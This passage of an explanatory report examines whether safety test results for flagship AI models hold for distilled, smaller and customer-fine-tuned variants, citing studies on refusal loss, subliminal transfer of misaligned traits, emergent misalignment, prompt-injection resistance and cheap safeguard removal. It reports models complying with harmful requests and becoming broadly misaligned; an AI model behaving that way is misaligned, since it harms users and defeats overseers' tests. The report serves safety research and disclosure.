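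That is encouraging for developers who want to use cheap tests, but the judges underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, which differed from the reference models and were much better at mathematics. The cybersecurity predictions go back only to late 2025, so they don't show whether the method would have predicted a similar change in hacking ability. Predictions from a reference model are probably least reliable for a variant trained in a new way.

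### Which abilities distillation passes on

A distilled variant's abilities may not shrink evenly. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) separated two things that a student model might learn from its teacher: facts, and the skill of combining facts over several steps. They studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. They name Gemini and Qwen among the models that use this method.

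Tang and Yang's "facts" were 25 tables of random digits, which a model could only memorise. The student first learned 20 tables and how to use them in a simple chain, where each step takes the previous result. One teacher then learned the remaining five tables. Another learned to solve branching problems, which require working out separate parts and combining them later. They distilled each teacher into a copy of the original student and repeated the experiment with four base models.

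The student models learned the skill far better than the facts. After training with the teacher that could solve branching problems, they solved 79.10 per cent of problems with structures they had not been trained on, compared with 0.72 per cent in the control group. When the teacher had instead learned the new tables, the students correctly answered only 13.12 per cent of simple questions about them.

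The main reason was the formula for comparing the two models. The loss that Hinton and colleagues used, now called forward KL, weights each possible token by the teacher's probability. Standard on-policy distillation uses reverse KL, which weights it by the student's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

If the student gives the right answer a probability $q_i$ close to zero, the term for that answer almost disappears, so training does little to raise that probability. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy on the new tables rose from 10.95 to 54.10 per cent in one model and from 32.95 to 94.10 per cent in another.

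A similar difference appeared on ordinary tasks. Distillation with reverse KL raised a small Qwen model's score on competition mathematics from 17.41 to 23.88 per cent. Its score on questions about events in 2026 fell slightly, from 11.25 to 9.64 per cent, even though its teacher scored 84.55 per cent. The student and teacher were the same size in both parts of the study, so the results show what distillation transfers but don't measure what a model loses by being smaller.

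*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compares distillation with ordinary training on the same text, at two stages. The student models had 1 billion parameters (trained numbers), and their teachers had 1, 7 or 13 billion. When the student started from scratch, moderate distillation with forward KL improved both reasoning and factual recall. When the student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved its reasoning, but the student learned facts more slowly than it did with ordinary training.

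They attribute the problem to the teacher's uncertainty about some facts. By the later stage, the student had learned 67 per cent of the facts the teacher was most certain about but only 5 per cent of those it was least certain about, so the teacher gave weak guidance on most of what remained. He and colleagues largely solved the problem by using the teacher only where it was confident. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, this raised average reasoning performance by 71 per cent over ordinary training and reduced factual recall by only one percentage point.

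Both studies suggest that a distilled variant may come closer to its flagship in multi-step work, such as coding or hacking, than in knowledge of rare facts. The results for 3.5 Flash partly fit this pattern. It scored higher than 3.1 Pro on agentic tasks and lower on academic questions, but its lower score on abstract puzzles does not fit. The studies used models of at most 13 billion parameters, and neither Google nor OpenAI has disclosed enough about its training to show whether the findings apply to Flash or Luna.

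A smaller model's gaps in factual knowledge may also provide limited protection. A user can paste in a scientific paper or let the model search the web, and a variant that has kept most of the flagship's reasoning ability may be able to use that information. A biology test without access to sources could therefore underestimate the danger of such a variant.

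## Does safe behaviour survive distillation and smaller size?

If a flagship model can't carry out a dangerous task, a weaker variant probably can't either. The same reasoning doesn't apply to safe behaviour, because whether a model refuses a harmful request depends mainly on its training, and a weaker model may have learned to refuse less reliably.

Suppose a model complies with a share $w$ of harmful requests, and a share $c$ of those answers would actually help the person asking. The rate of harmful help is then

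$$h = w \times c$$

A flagship that complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests, and gives useful help in 80 per cent of those cases, gives useful help with 1.6 per cent of harmful requests overall. A weaker variant that complies with 10 per cent, and gives useful help in only 40 per cent of those cases, has an overall rate of 4 per cent. Low ability does not protect against other faults, such as stating falsehoods or overwriting files, and may make them more common.

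### Behaviour by size in GPT-5.6

The GPT-5.6 card has a few behavioural results for all three sizes. Higher is better in each row.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through connected apps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Prompt injection in search and function calls | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 57.0 | 55.8 |
| HealthBench Professional (for clinicians) | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 |

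If the prompt-injection scores are shares of attacks resisted, Terra, the mid-sized model, failed to resist 5.4 per cent of the attacks in search and function calls, compared with 9.0 per cent for Sol and 10.3 per cent for Luna. OpenAI doesn't explain why Terra did best. It also doesn't give the number of attacks, so the small gap between Sol and Luna may be noise. All three did much better than GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose score of 0.697 would mean it failed to resist 30.3 per cent.

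Larger models tended to make fewer factual errors in conversations that users had flagged, but the largest GPT-5 model gave the most false answers on SimpleQA. How models rank can therefore differ even between two tests of truthfulness.

Larger models also did better at completing complex tasks without overwriting a user's changes. This score measures both ability and care, so a small model can lose points just by failing the task. The order reversed for control over the chain of thought, where Terra had the lower, and therefore safer, score.

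Judging Terra by Sol's results would therefore have made it look worse than it was on prompt injection and chain-of-thought control, and better than it was on factual errors and avoiding data loss. The card can't show whether size or training caused these differences, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it made the smaller models. Research on open models shows the effects of distillation more clearly.

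### What a distilled student learns from

DeepSeek distilled its large reasoning model, R1, by fine-tuning six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples generated using R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek had put R1 through a stage of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model, built from 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the distilled models and documented no safety training for them.

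The student is trained on prompts and the teacher's reasoning and answers, but not on the safety reward model's scores or the replies the teacher would have given to other prompts. Its training data therefore includes refusals only if the developer gave the teacher harmful prompts and kept the replies. A developer who wants worked solutions in mathematics and programming has little reason to do this, and a filter that keeps only correct solutions would remove any refusals. If 0.1 per cent of 800,000 prompts were harmful and the teacher refused 90 per cent of them, the student would be trained on 720 refusals.

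A student may also start from a model that already refuses harmful requests and then lose some of that behaviour. According to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), safety post-training often makes only modest changes to a model's weights, and later training on an unrelated subject can overwrite them.

Training on reasoning traces may also weaken a student's refusals. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* that ordinary models usually refuse at once, while R1 models reason first and refuse only if they conclude that the request is unsafe. A student that had learned to begin its answer with a refusal now learns to begin with reasoning. Its old habit probably has less effect once it is reasoning, and the new training may contain few examples of reasoning that ends in a refusal.

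Small models can receive safety training. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B from a much larger model and did not train it with reinforcement learning, but OpenAI explicitly trained its small open model gpt-oss-20b to reason about safety policies.

### How safe the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models are

Zhou and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter distilled model with both R1 and Llama 3.3, the model DeepSeek had started from. All figures are percentages.

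| Test | Safer is | Llama 3.3 | Distilled 70B | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers on AIR-Bench (general safety policies) | Higher | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Safe answers to requests for help with cyberattacks | Higher | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Safe answers in a test of code-interpreter misuse | Higher | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing conversations with no attempted attack | Higher | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
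| Attack success rate, jailbreaks | Lower | 82.1 | 74.6 | 73.9 |
| Attack success rate, prompt injection | Lower | 25.1 | 39.0 | 40.2 |

The distilled model was less safe than Llama 3.3 on five of the six tests. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it was less safe on all six, but their jailbreak results contradict this. The distilled model scored within about a point of R1 on jailbreaks and prompt injection.

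On AIR-Bench and the code test, the distilled model was less safe than either R1 or Llama 3.3, the two models it came from. The AIR-Bench gap is too large to be chance, since the benchmark has 5,694 prompts. A customer could have read good safety documentation for both original models and still wrongly assumed that the distilled model would be at least as safe as the worse of the two.

The distilled model was also a more skilled attacker than Llama 3.3. In the phishing test, an automatic grader scored its persuasion and other social skills 1.96 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.61 for Llama 3.3 and 2.89 for R1. Distillation increased both $w$ and $c$ in the formula above.

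A Chinese-language study of all six distilled models had more mixed results. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared each one with the instruction-tuned version of the model it was built on. Each cell gives the instruction-tuned model's figure first, then the distilled model's.

| Distilled model | Accuracy at identifying risky content | Harmful answers to risky questions |
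|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

Four of the six distilled models were worse at identifying risky content, but four gave fewer harmful answers. The 7B and 70B models were in both groups. Accuracy on discrimination fell for every model, with the largest drop, 25 points, in the 7B model.

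Some of these comparisons do not show the same model before and after distillation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that DeepSeek built the 7B and 8B models on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but Zhang and colleagues compared them with the instruction-tuned versions. If that is right, those two models had less safety training to lose. The 70B comparison is clearer because both studies use Llama 3.3 as the baseline.

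Further fine-tuning can add some of the missing safe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and all six distilled models on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with reasoning. Accuracy at identifying risky content rose by 10.72 per cent and the refusal rate by 18.39 per cent, with no notable loss of reasoning ability.

DeepSeek's documentation gave users little warning of any of this. The README is also the model card in DeepSeek's public repository for the 70B model. DeepInfra, a hosting company, shows a copy on its page *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B*. In that copy, the evaluation section has scores for mathematics, science and programming, and the next section is the licence. DeepSeek does state in the README that it fine-tuned existing open models on R1's output.

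The safety statement in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the main model, rates R1's own safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as superior when R1 runs with DeepSeek's risk control system. Users can't infer from either rating how safe a distilled model is, especially one running without that system.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can miss safe behaviour that its training data lacks, but it can also pick up unwanted behaviour that nobody can see in the data. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the basic experiment:

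1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student many times what its favourite animal is.

In some cases, the student names the teacher's favourite animal far more often after training than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only for a few animals with a small Qwen model. Students trained on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher also became misaligned, so the effect isn't limited to harmless preferences.

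Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on a shared starting model. In simplified form, suppose the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that produced the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ measures how the outputs respond to each weight. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

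$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. The derivation holds only if the two models start from the same weights.

Later experiments have given conflicting results about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues used low-rank updates to train a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The Qwen model answered "wolf" 8.9 per cent of the time before training. Afterwards it did so 50.4 per cent of the time at the best rank, but only 10.3 per cent at a much higher one. In the best case, the figure fell to 12.9 per cent when they tested the model without the system prompt used in training. The effect disappeared when they updated all the weights, and they concluded that it was a fragile artefact of low-rank training.

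Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find subliminal learning when they updated all the weights of a small model called Pythia. They also varied how much the teacher and student had in common, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control, and the median increase in those cases. The first four rows are for Pythia models.

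| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

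A shared starting point is therefore not strictly necessary, but the effect is usually much weaker without one. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued two months earlier that a shared starting point was necessary. Tang and colleagues tested only small models, with at most about a billion parameters, and needed many runs with different training settings to detect the weaker effects.

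A larger-scale test found little or no transfer when the teacher and student were based on different models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was based on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and had learned to count letters. Training another copy of the same model on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions raised its letter-counting accuracy from about 27 per cent to as much as 59.8 per cent. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control.

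This suggests that the risk is greatest when a developer distils one version of a model into another that started from the same weights. A specialised version could be made this way. A smaller model with its own initial weights is probably at much lower risk.

The distillation method also affects how misaligned a student becomes. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers misaligned by training them on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. The students started from the same aligned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and trained only on harmless prompts. They still became misaligned, and more strongly when they learned from the teacher's probabilities than when they copied its text.

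Bad behaviour can pass from teacher to student even in on-policy distillation, where the teacher writes none of the training text, so a developer can't rule out the problem by inspecting that text. Good behaviour can pass on in the same way. Askin and colleagues found that distillation from an aligned teacher restored alignment in misaligned models.

### Equal scores at release, unequal durability

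Shang and colleagues tested whether safety learned through distillation lasts. Their main teacher model was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into pre-training by rewriting risky web pages as safer text, refusals and educational articles. The student models all started from SmolLM2-1.7B, which is the same size but had ordinary pre-training. All the models compared received safety post-training.

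Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on one pass through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no harmful content. They measured the average attack success rate across four sets of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Before | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with safety post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
| SmolLM2, with safety post-training and no distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
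| Student of an ordinary teacher with safety post-training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| Student of SafeLM, trained on SafeLM's text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| Student of SafeLM, trained on its own text (on-policy) | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |

Before the mathematics training, the two students of SafeLM were 0.15 points apart, so a system card would have made them look equally safe. Afterwards, the student trained on SafeLM's text complied with harmful requests three times as often as the other. It also did slightly worse than the model with no distillation, although it had started out much safer.

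The likely reason is that the two students were trained on different examples. A student that copies its teacher's text learns only from answers a safe model would write. In on-policy distillation, the student may begin a harmful answer itself, and the teacher then corrects it word by word. On harmful prompts, this method reduced the probability of harmful words far more than copying did.

A model that looks safer before fine-tuning can be less safe afterwards. When Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary safety post-training gave an attack success rate of 0.55 per cent, against 1.70 per cent for on-policy distillation from SafeLM. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the rates were 18.74 and 11.57 per cent. They also compared two versions of a model that handles images. Both started at 0 per cent, but after fine-tuning on science questions, one rose to 33.26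 per cent and the other to 8.82 per cent.

Behavioural test results at release are weak evidence of how a variant will behave after a customer fine-tunes it or the developer updates it, even if the developer tested the variant itself instead of relying on the flagship's results. Two variants can get the same score even though one has learned safe behaviour thoroughly and the other only superficially.

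SafeLM kept its safety best even though it was by far the least capable model, so a less capable model doesn't necessarily lose its safety more easily. Its general ability score is the average of four tests. On one of them, MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it scored 26.56 per cent, where guessing would get about 25 per cent.

The study used only one safety-pretrained teacher and student language models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size in commercial models. In a separate test, Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful examples. At 10 per cent harmful data, the on-policy student's attack success rate was 51.0 per cent, compared with 57.4 per cent for the model with ordinary safety post-training. At 20 per cent and above, the student no longer had an advantage.

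## What customer fine-tuning does to tested behaviour

Shang and colleagues weakened their models' refusals by fine-tuning only on school mathematics problems. A business may have a similar effect when it fine-tunes a developer's tested model on its own data, and no public card describes the resulting model.

### From uploaded examples to a new model

Suppose a retailer wants a model to sort customer messages into categories the retailer has defined. Following OpenAI's programmer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the retailer chooses a base model and uploads a file of example messages with the answers it wants, and OpenAI trains the model on them. The file needs at least 10 examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. Training takes a few minutes or hours and gives the retailer a private model with its own ID.

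One training job can produce several models. OpenAI saves a copy after each of the last three passes through the data, and the customer can use any of them. A customer can also fine-tune an already fine-tuned model, or distil a larger model into a smaller one, such as GPT-4.1 into GPT-4.1 mini.

The provider can check the data before training and the model afterwards. Microsoft described both checks in its Azure documentation in March 2025. If the data contained harmful content above a set severity, the training job failed and Microsoft told the customer which categories, such as violence or self-harm, were responsible. After training, Microsoft tested the model for harmful answers before the customer could deploy it. OpenAI also tests the finished model and blocks it if too many answers fail in any one category. The customer learns which categories failed, and can then change the data and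 try again.

Screening the training data would stop a file full of abuse, but not a file of harmless shopping questions, even if training on them makes the model refuse less often. Only a test of the fine-tuned model can detect that change. Passing the test means only that the failure rate is below a limit. If the limit were 5 per cent, a model whose failure rate had risen from 1 to 4 per cent would still pass. OpenAI's categories include violence and sexual content, and a model could pass on both even if it had become worse at resisting prompt injection.

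The outcome can also depend on when the provider runs the test. A developer reported on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed OpenAI's safety tests, although a model trained earlier on the same data with the same settings had passed. The data were questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. This is only one developer's account, but one of the two results was probably wrong.

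OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations to check that the model suits their use. In Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, Microsoft lets ordinary users in a customer's organisation train a model but requires a higher role to deploy it. The customer can therefore have someone else review the model before release, but that reviewer still needs test results.

### Which models customers can still fine-tune

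OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, new organisations lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, it stopped new training jobs for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models.

In June 2026, OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which it had released without a system card. Most of OpenAI's detailed cards therefore cover models that customers can't fine-tune, and customers who do fine-tune have much less information about the model they start from.

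OpenAI plans to shut down fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano models on October 23, 2026, and recommends GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement. That model apparently has no system card either. A customer who switches would have to repeat their safety tests, because GPT-5.4 nano is a different base model and lacks the customer's fine-tuning.

OpenAI also plans to close its Evals platform, which customers could use to test their models, on November 30, 2026. It has published a guide to moving to another tool, Promptfoo. Customers can still run the evaluations OpenAI recommends but have to set them up elsewhere.

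Customer fine-tuning will continue without OpenAI's service. Microsoft still offered it in Foundry in May 2026, and anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are downloadable. Someone who does so may have no provider to screen the data or test the result.

### What system cards say about fine-tuned models

In the GPT-5.6 card's chapter on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI warns that further fine-tuning could bring out more capability than its tests did. It gives no similar warning next to the results for forbidden content, although fine-tuning can change those too.

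None of the main tests in the card used a customer's fine-tuned model. The closest is SecureBio's evaluation of a "railfree" version of Sol, presumably one with fewer built-in refusals. This version scored 85 per cent on ReproBAIT, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce biological AI models from published papers, compared with 82 per cent for GPT-5.5. The test helps measure what Sol can do when refusals don't limit it, but it doesn't show how Sol's refusals would change if a company trained it on invoices or customer messages.

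OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, the models it released with downloadable weights in August 2025. Because anyone could retrain them, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It reported that even this version did not reach the High level. The test provides direct evidence about the capabilities of modified copies, at least those made with similar methods and resources.

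The gpt-oss assessment was designed around an attacker, though, and an ordinary customer presents a different risk. A bank that fine-tunes a model on loan applications doesn't want to make it dangerous, but may not notice that the model has started to comply with harmful requests. A developer could help by fine-tuning its own model on a few typical business datasets and publishing how much its refusal rates change.

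### How ordinary training data can weaken refusals

As early as 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues warned in the title of a paper that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". Stanford HAI argued in a policy brief on the paper that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Qi's group and several later ones also found that deliberately removing a model's safeguards is cheap and takes little training data.

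Well-meaning customers can also have a few harmful examples in their data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues in which a small percentage of harmful examples in otherwise harmless data reduced safety. A company that trains a model on years of support chats could easily miss a few abusive replies.

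Clean data can have a similar effect. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on four ordinary tasks, using 9,000 examples per task. The models learned to sort news by topic, judge whether a text was positive or negative, decide whether one sentence follows from another, or answer yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues then measured how often the models complied with three sets of harmful requests.

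The average attack success rate rose from 32.21 per cent before fine-tuning to 39.91 per cent after. For each model and task, the table gives the average over the three sets, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Before | News topics | Positive or negative | Sentence pairs | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 43.1% | 49.2% | 36.2% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 60.0% | 50.6% | 47.4% | 45.9% |
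| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.2% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 20.2% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 44.8% | 34.1% |

The rate rose in 17 of the 20 cases, but by very different amounts. Qwen3-1.7B's rate rose from 28.6 to 53.3 per cent after training to tell positive texts from negative ones. GLM-4-9B's rate barely changed on average, and Llama-3-8B became slightly safer after training on yes-or-no questions.

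Model family seems to explain these differences better than size or initial safety does. All three Qwen models got worse by at least 10 points on average, compared with 3.5 for Llama and 0.5 for GLM, but with only one Llama and one GLM model, it is hard to be sure. Qwen2.5-7B lost about as much safety as the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Qwen3-1.7B got worse by the largest average amount even though it started as the second-safest model. The number of examples was the same every time, so it can't explain the differences.

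The task matters too, and its effect varies by model. Fine-tuning models to judge whether texts were positive or negative did the most damage on average, but for Llama the sentence-pair task did slightly more. A customer therefore can't reliably predict the effect from results for the same task on a different model.

Researchers have several explanations for why harmless training has this effect. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, list three among others:

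- Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, so a model that learns to begin differently may stop refusing.
- The changes that improve performance on a task may conflict with those that keep the model safe.
- Safe behaviour may depend on the weights staying within a limited range, which even small changes can take them out of.

The first explanation fits the results for positive and negative texts, where the model is trained thousands of times to answer immediately. But it can't be the full explanation, because training on yes-or-no questions, which also require an immediate answer, did the least damage on average.

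### Why the size of the loss is uncertain

The measured attack success rate depends heavily on which AI model judges whether an answer is harmful. Wang and colleagues mainly used a small model trained for this purpose. By its count, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B complied with 42.9 per cent of harmful requests. A different AI judge counted only 80 successful attacks in a sample of 2,400 answers from these versions, or 3.3 per cent.

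Fine-tuning made the model less safe according to both judges. Successful attacks rose by about 35 per cent under the first judge and by about 43 per cent, from 56 to 80, under the second. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than the exact rate of successful attacks. A company that measures a 5 per cent attack success rate on its own fine-tuned model can't conclude that the model is safer than a base model with a published rate of 30 per cent unless both tests used the same requests and judge.

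Han and Takahashi tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published, which are closer to what a company might download. They compared eight variants of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B with the official instruction-tuned versions. Their safety score combines five tests covering harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection, with higher scores being safer.

The safety score fell by an average of 4.9 points for the Llama models and rose by an average of 0.7 points for the Qwen models. The Llama average somewhat overstates the effect of customer fine-tuning, because one of the eight models is Meta's base model, which had not been instruction-tuned. Without it, the average drop is 3.1 points. Both groups also include models that their makers deliberately made less safe.

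The results behind the averages differ widely. In the table, a positive figure is an improvement in percentage points. The last column shows the change in how readily the model accepts harmless requests.

| Fine-tuned model | Purpose or training data | Safety | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, with a content-safety dataset | -14.16 | -0.77 |
| Llama, code-instruct | Writing code | -3.05 | +12.59 |
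| Llama, Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions step by step | +6.19 | -0.54 |
| Qwen, Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | -13.45 | -9.01 |
| Qwen, hh_harmful | Harmful examples | -2.66 | -18.62 |
| Qwen, Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using software tools | +18.47 | -29.65 |

A model's stated purpose poorly predicted its safety. The Llama model trained on a content-safety dataset lost 14 points on its safety score, while the Qwen model trained on harmful examples lost fewer than 3. The tool-use model gained more than 18 points but also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, which the safety score does not show.

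Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. Han and Takahashi used three AI judges and took the majority view. In a check of answers from models they had tried to repair, all three judges agreed only about 22 per cent of the time. Han and Takahashi also found that using a single judge could reverse the measured effect of the repair on safety.

A check of the model's internals did not provide a good shortcut. For each model, Han and Takahashi calculated a refusal direction, $r$, the main difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. They then compared the directions before and after fine-tuning:

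$$\cos(r_{\text{before}}, r_{\text{after}}) = \frac{r_{\text{before}} \cdot r_{\text{after}}}{\|r_{\text{before}}\|\,\|r_{\text{after}}\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the direction has not changed. Among the Llama models, the values ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between this value and the overall loss in safety, usefulness and ability was only -0.23. Some models with a nearly unchanged direction still got much worse, including the competitive programming model. A customer who finds little change inside the model should therefore still test its answers.

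### Repairing a fine-tuned model

A loss of safety is not necessarily permanent. Wang and colleagues developed a low-rank update that customers can add after fine-tuning:

1. They take a safe model and make a copy with weakened safety.
2. They train a low-rank update that makes the weakened copy behave like the safe model again.
3. They keep the update only in the layers that respond most strongly to harmful prompts.
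4. They add it to a fine-tuned model and use a few safety examples to adjust its strength in each layer.

Across the five models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 39.91 to 28.44 per cent, slightly below the rate before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the four tasks stayed at about 90 per cent. For Qwen2.5-7B, on two of the three test sets, three earlier methods reduced the attack success rate from 47.5 per cent to between 36.8 and 40.6 per cent, while the new method reduced it to 33.8 per cent.

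These results suggest that a provider could offer safer fine-tuning without making it much less useful. But Wang and colleagues tested only single text requests, not long conversations or models that use tools. The update also works only for models with a compatible architecture. A customer who adds it would still need to check the repaired model.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves in areas unrelated to the training data. Fraser and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned much more broadly, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

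"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al., 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. This change did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in a model trained on insecure code that users said they needed for a computer security class.

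The last comparison is especially informative because the code was equally insecure and the difference was whether the user had asked for it. One plausible explanation is that the first model learned to be an assistant that harms its users without telling them, and then behaved that way on other subjects. Askin and colleagues found a similar result with bad medical advice, so the effect isn't limited to code.

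The ordinary checks could easily miss this problem. A filter for violent or hateful text is unlikely to reject a file of code, and a company that tests its fine-tuned model on programming tasks may never ask it about anything else. A typical company's code has far fewer flaws than the training data in this experiment, so the effect would probably be weaker. Still, customers should also test the model on questions outside its intended use.

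### How many published models document safety

Han and Takahashi also counted how many fine-tuned models come with information about safety. In January 2026, they found 2,688 models on Hugging Face derived from four popular small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They used keywords to select 1,298 model cards that mentioned fine-tuning or safety. They then used an AI judge to check whether each card explained the model's task, training method, dataset and safety aims or measures.

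Of the 2,688 models, 1,067 had a card that explained the task, but only 362 cards identified the training data and 147 mentioned safety aims or measures. Just 65 covered all four subjects. The table includes two larger models that Han and Takahashi examined in the same way.

| Base model | Derived models | Cards that mention safety aims or measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 60 | 4.8% |
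| Qwen3-1.7B | 562 | 41 | 7.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 324 | 36 | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 549 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 324 | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 12 | 9.1% |

The share was lowest for the distilled DeepSeek model, which had no documented safety training. Anyone who uses one of its 549 derivatives will therefore usually find no safety information for either the derivative or the DeepSeek model it is based on.

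Even the 147 cards that mention safety don't necessarily report any tests, because the AI judge checked only for aims or measures. A card can also mention safety because the model's maker removed it. Han and Takahashi put "Yes" in the safety column of their list of models for closer study for one model whose refusals had been removed, according to its card. The keyword search and the AI judge may also have missed some useful cards, so the 5.5 per cent is an estimate.

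This result looks very different from what Chae and colleagues found, which was that about three quarters of the 500 most-downloaded models had fields on safety. Popular models come mostly from organisations with the time to write a card, while many derivatives may be experiments that their makers never expected others to use. A company that chooses a less popular model will probably have to test it without safety results from its maker.

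The card for the base model is still useful to such a company because it shows which risks the developer looked for and how the model behaved before fine-tuning. But the company can't directly compare its own results with the scores in the card. OpenAI, for example, based its forbidden-content test on difficult conversations from its own products, which a customer probably can't obtain. The company would need to run the same tests on the base model and its fine-tuned version, with the same judge, to find out what fine-tuning changed.

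## What laws and company frameworks require for variants

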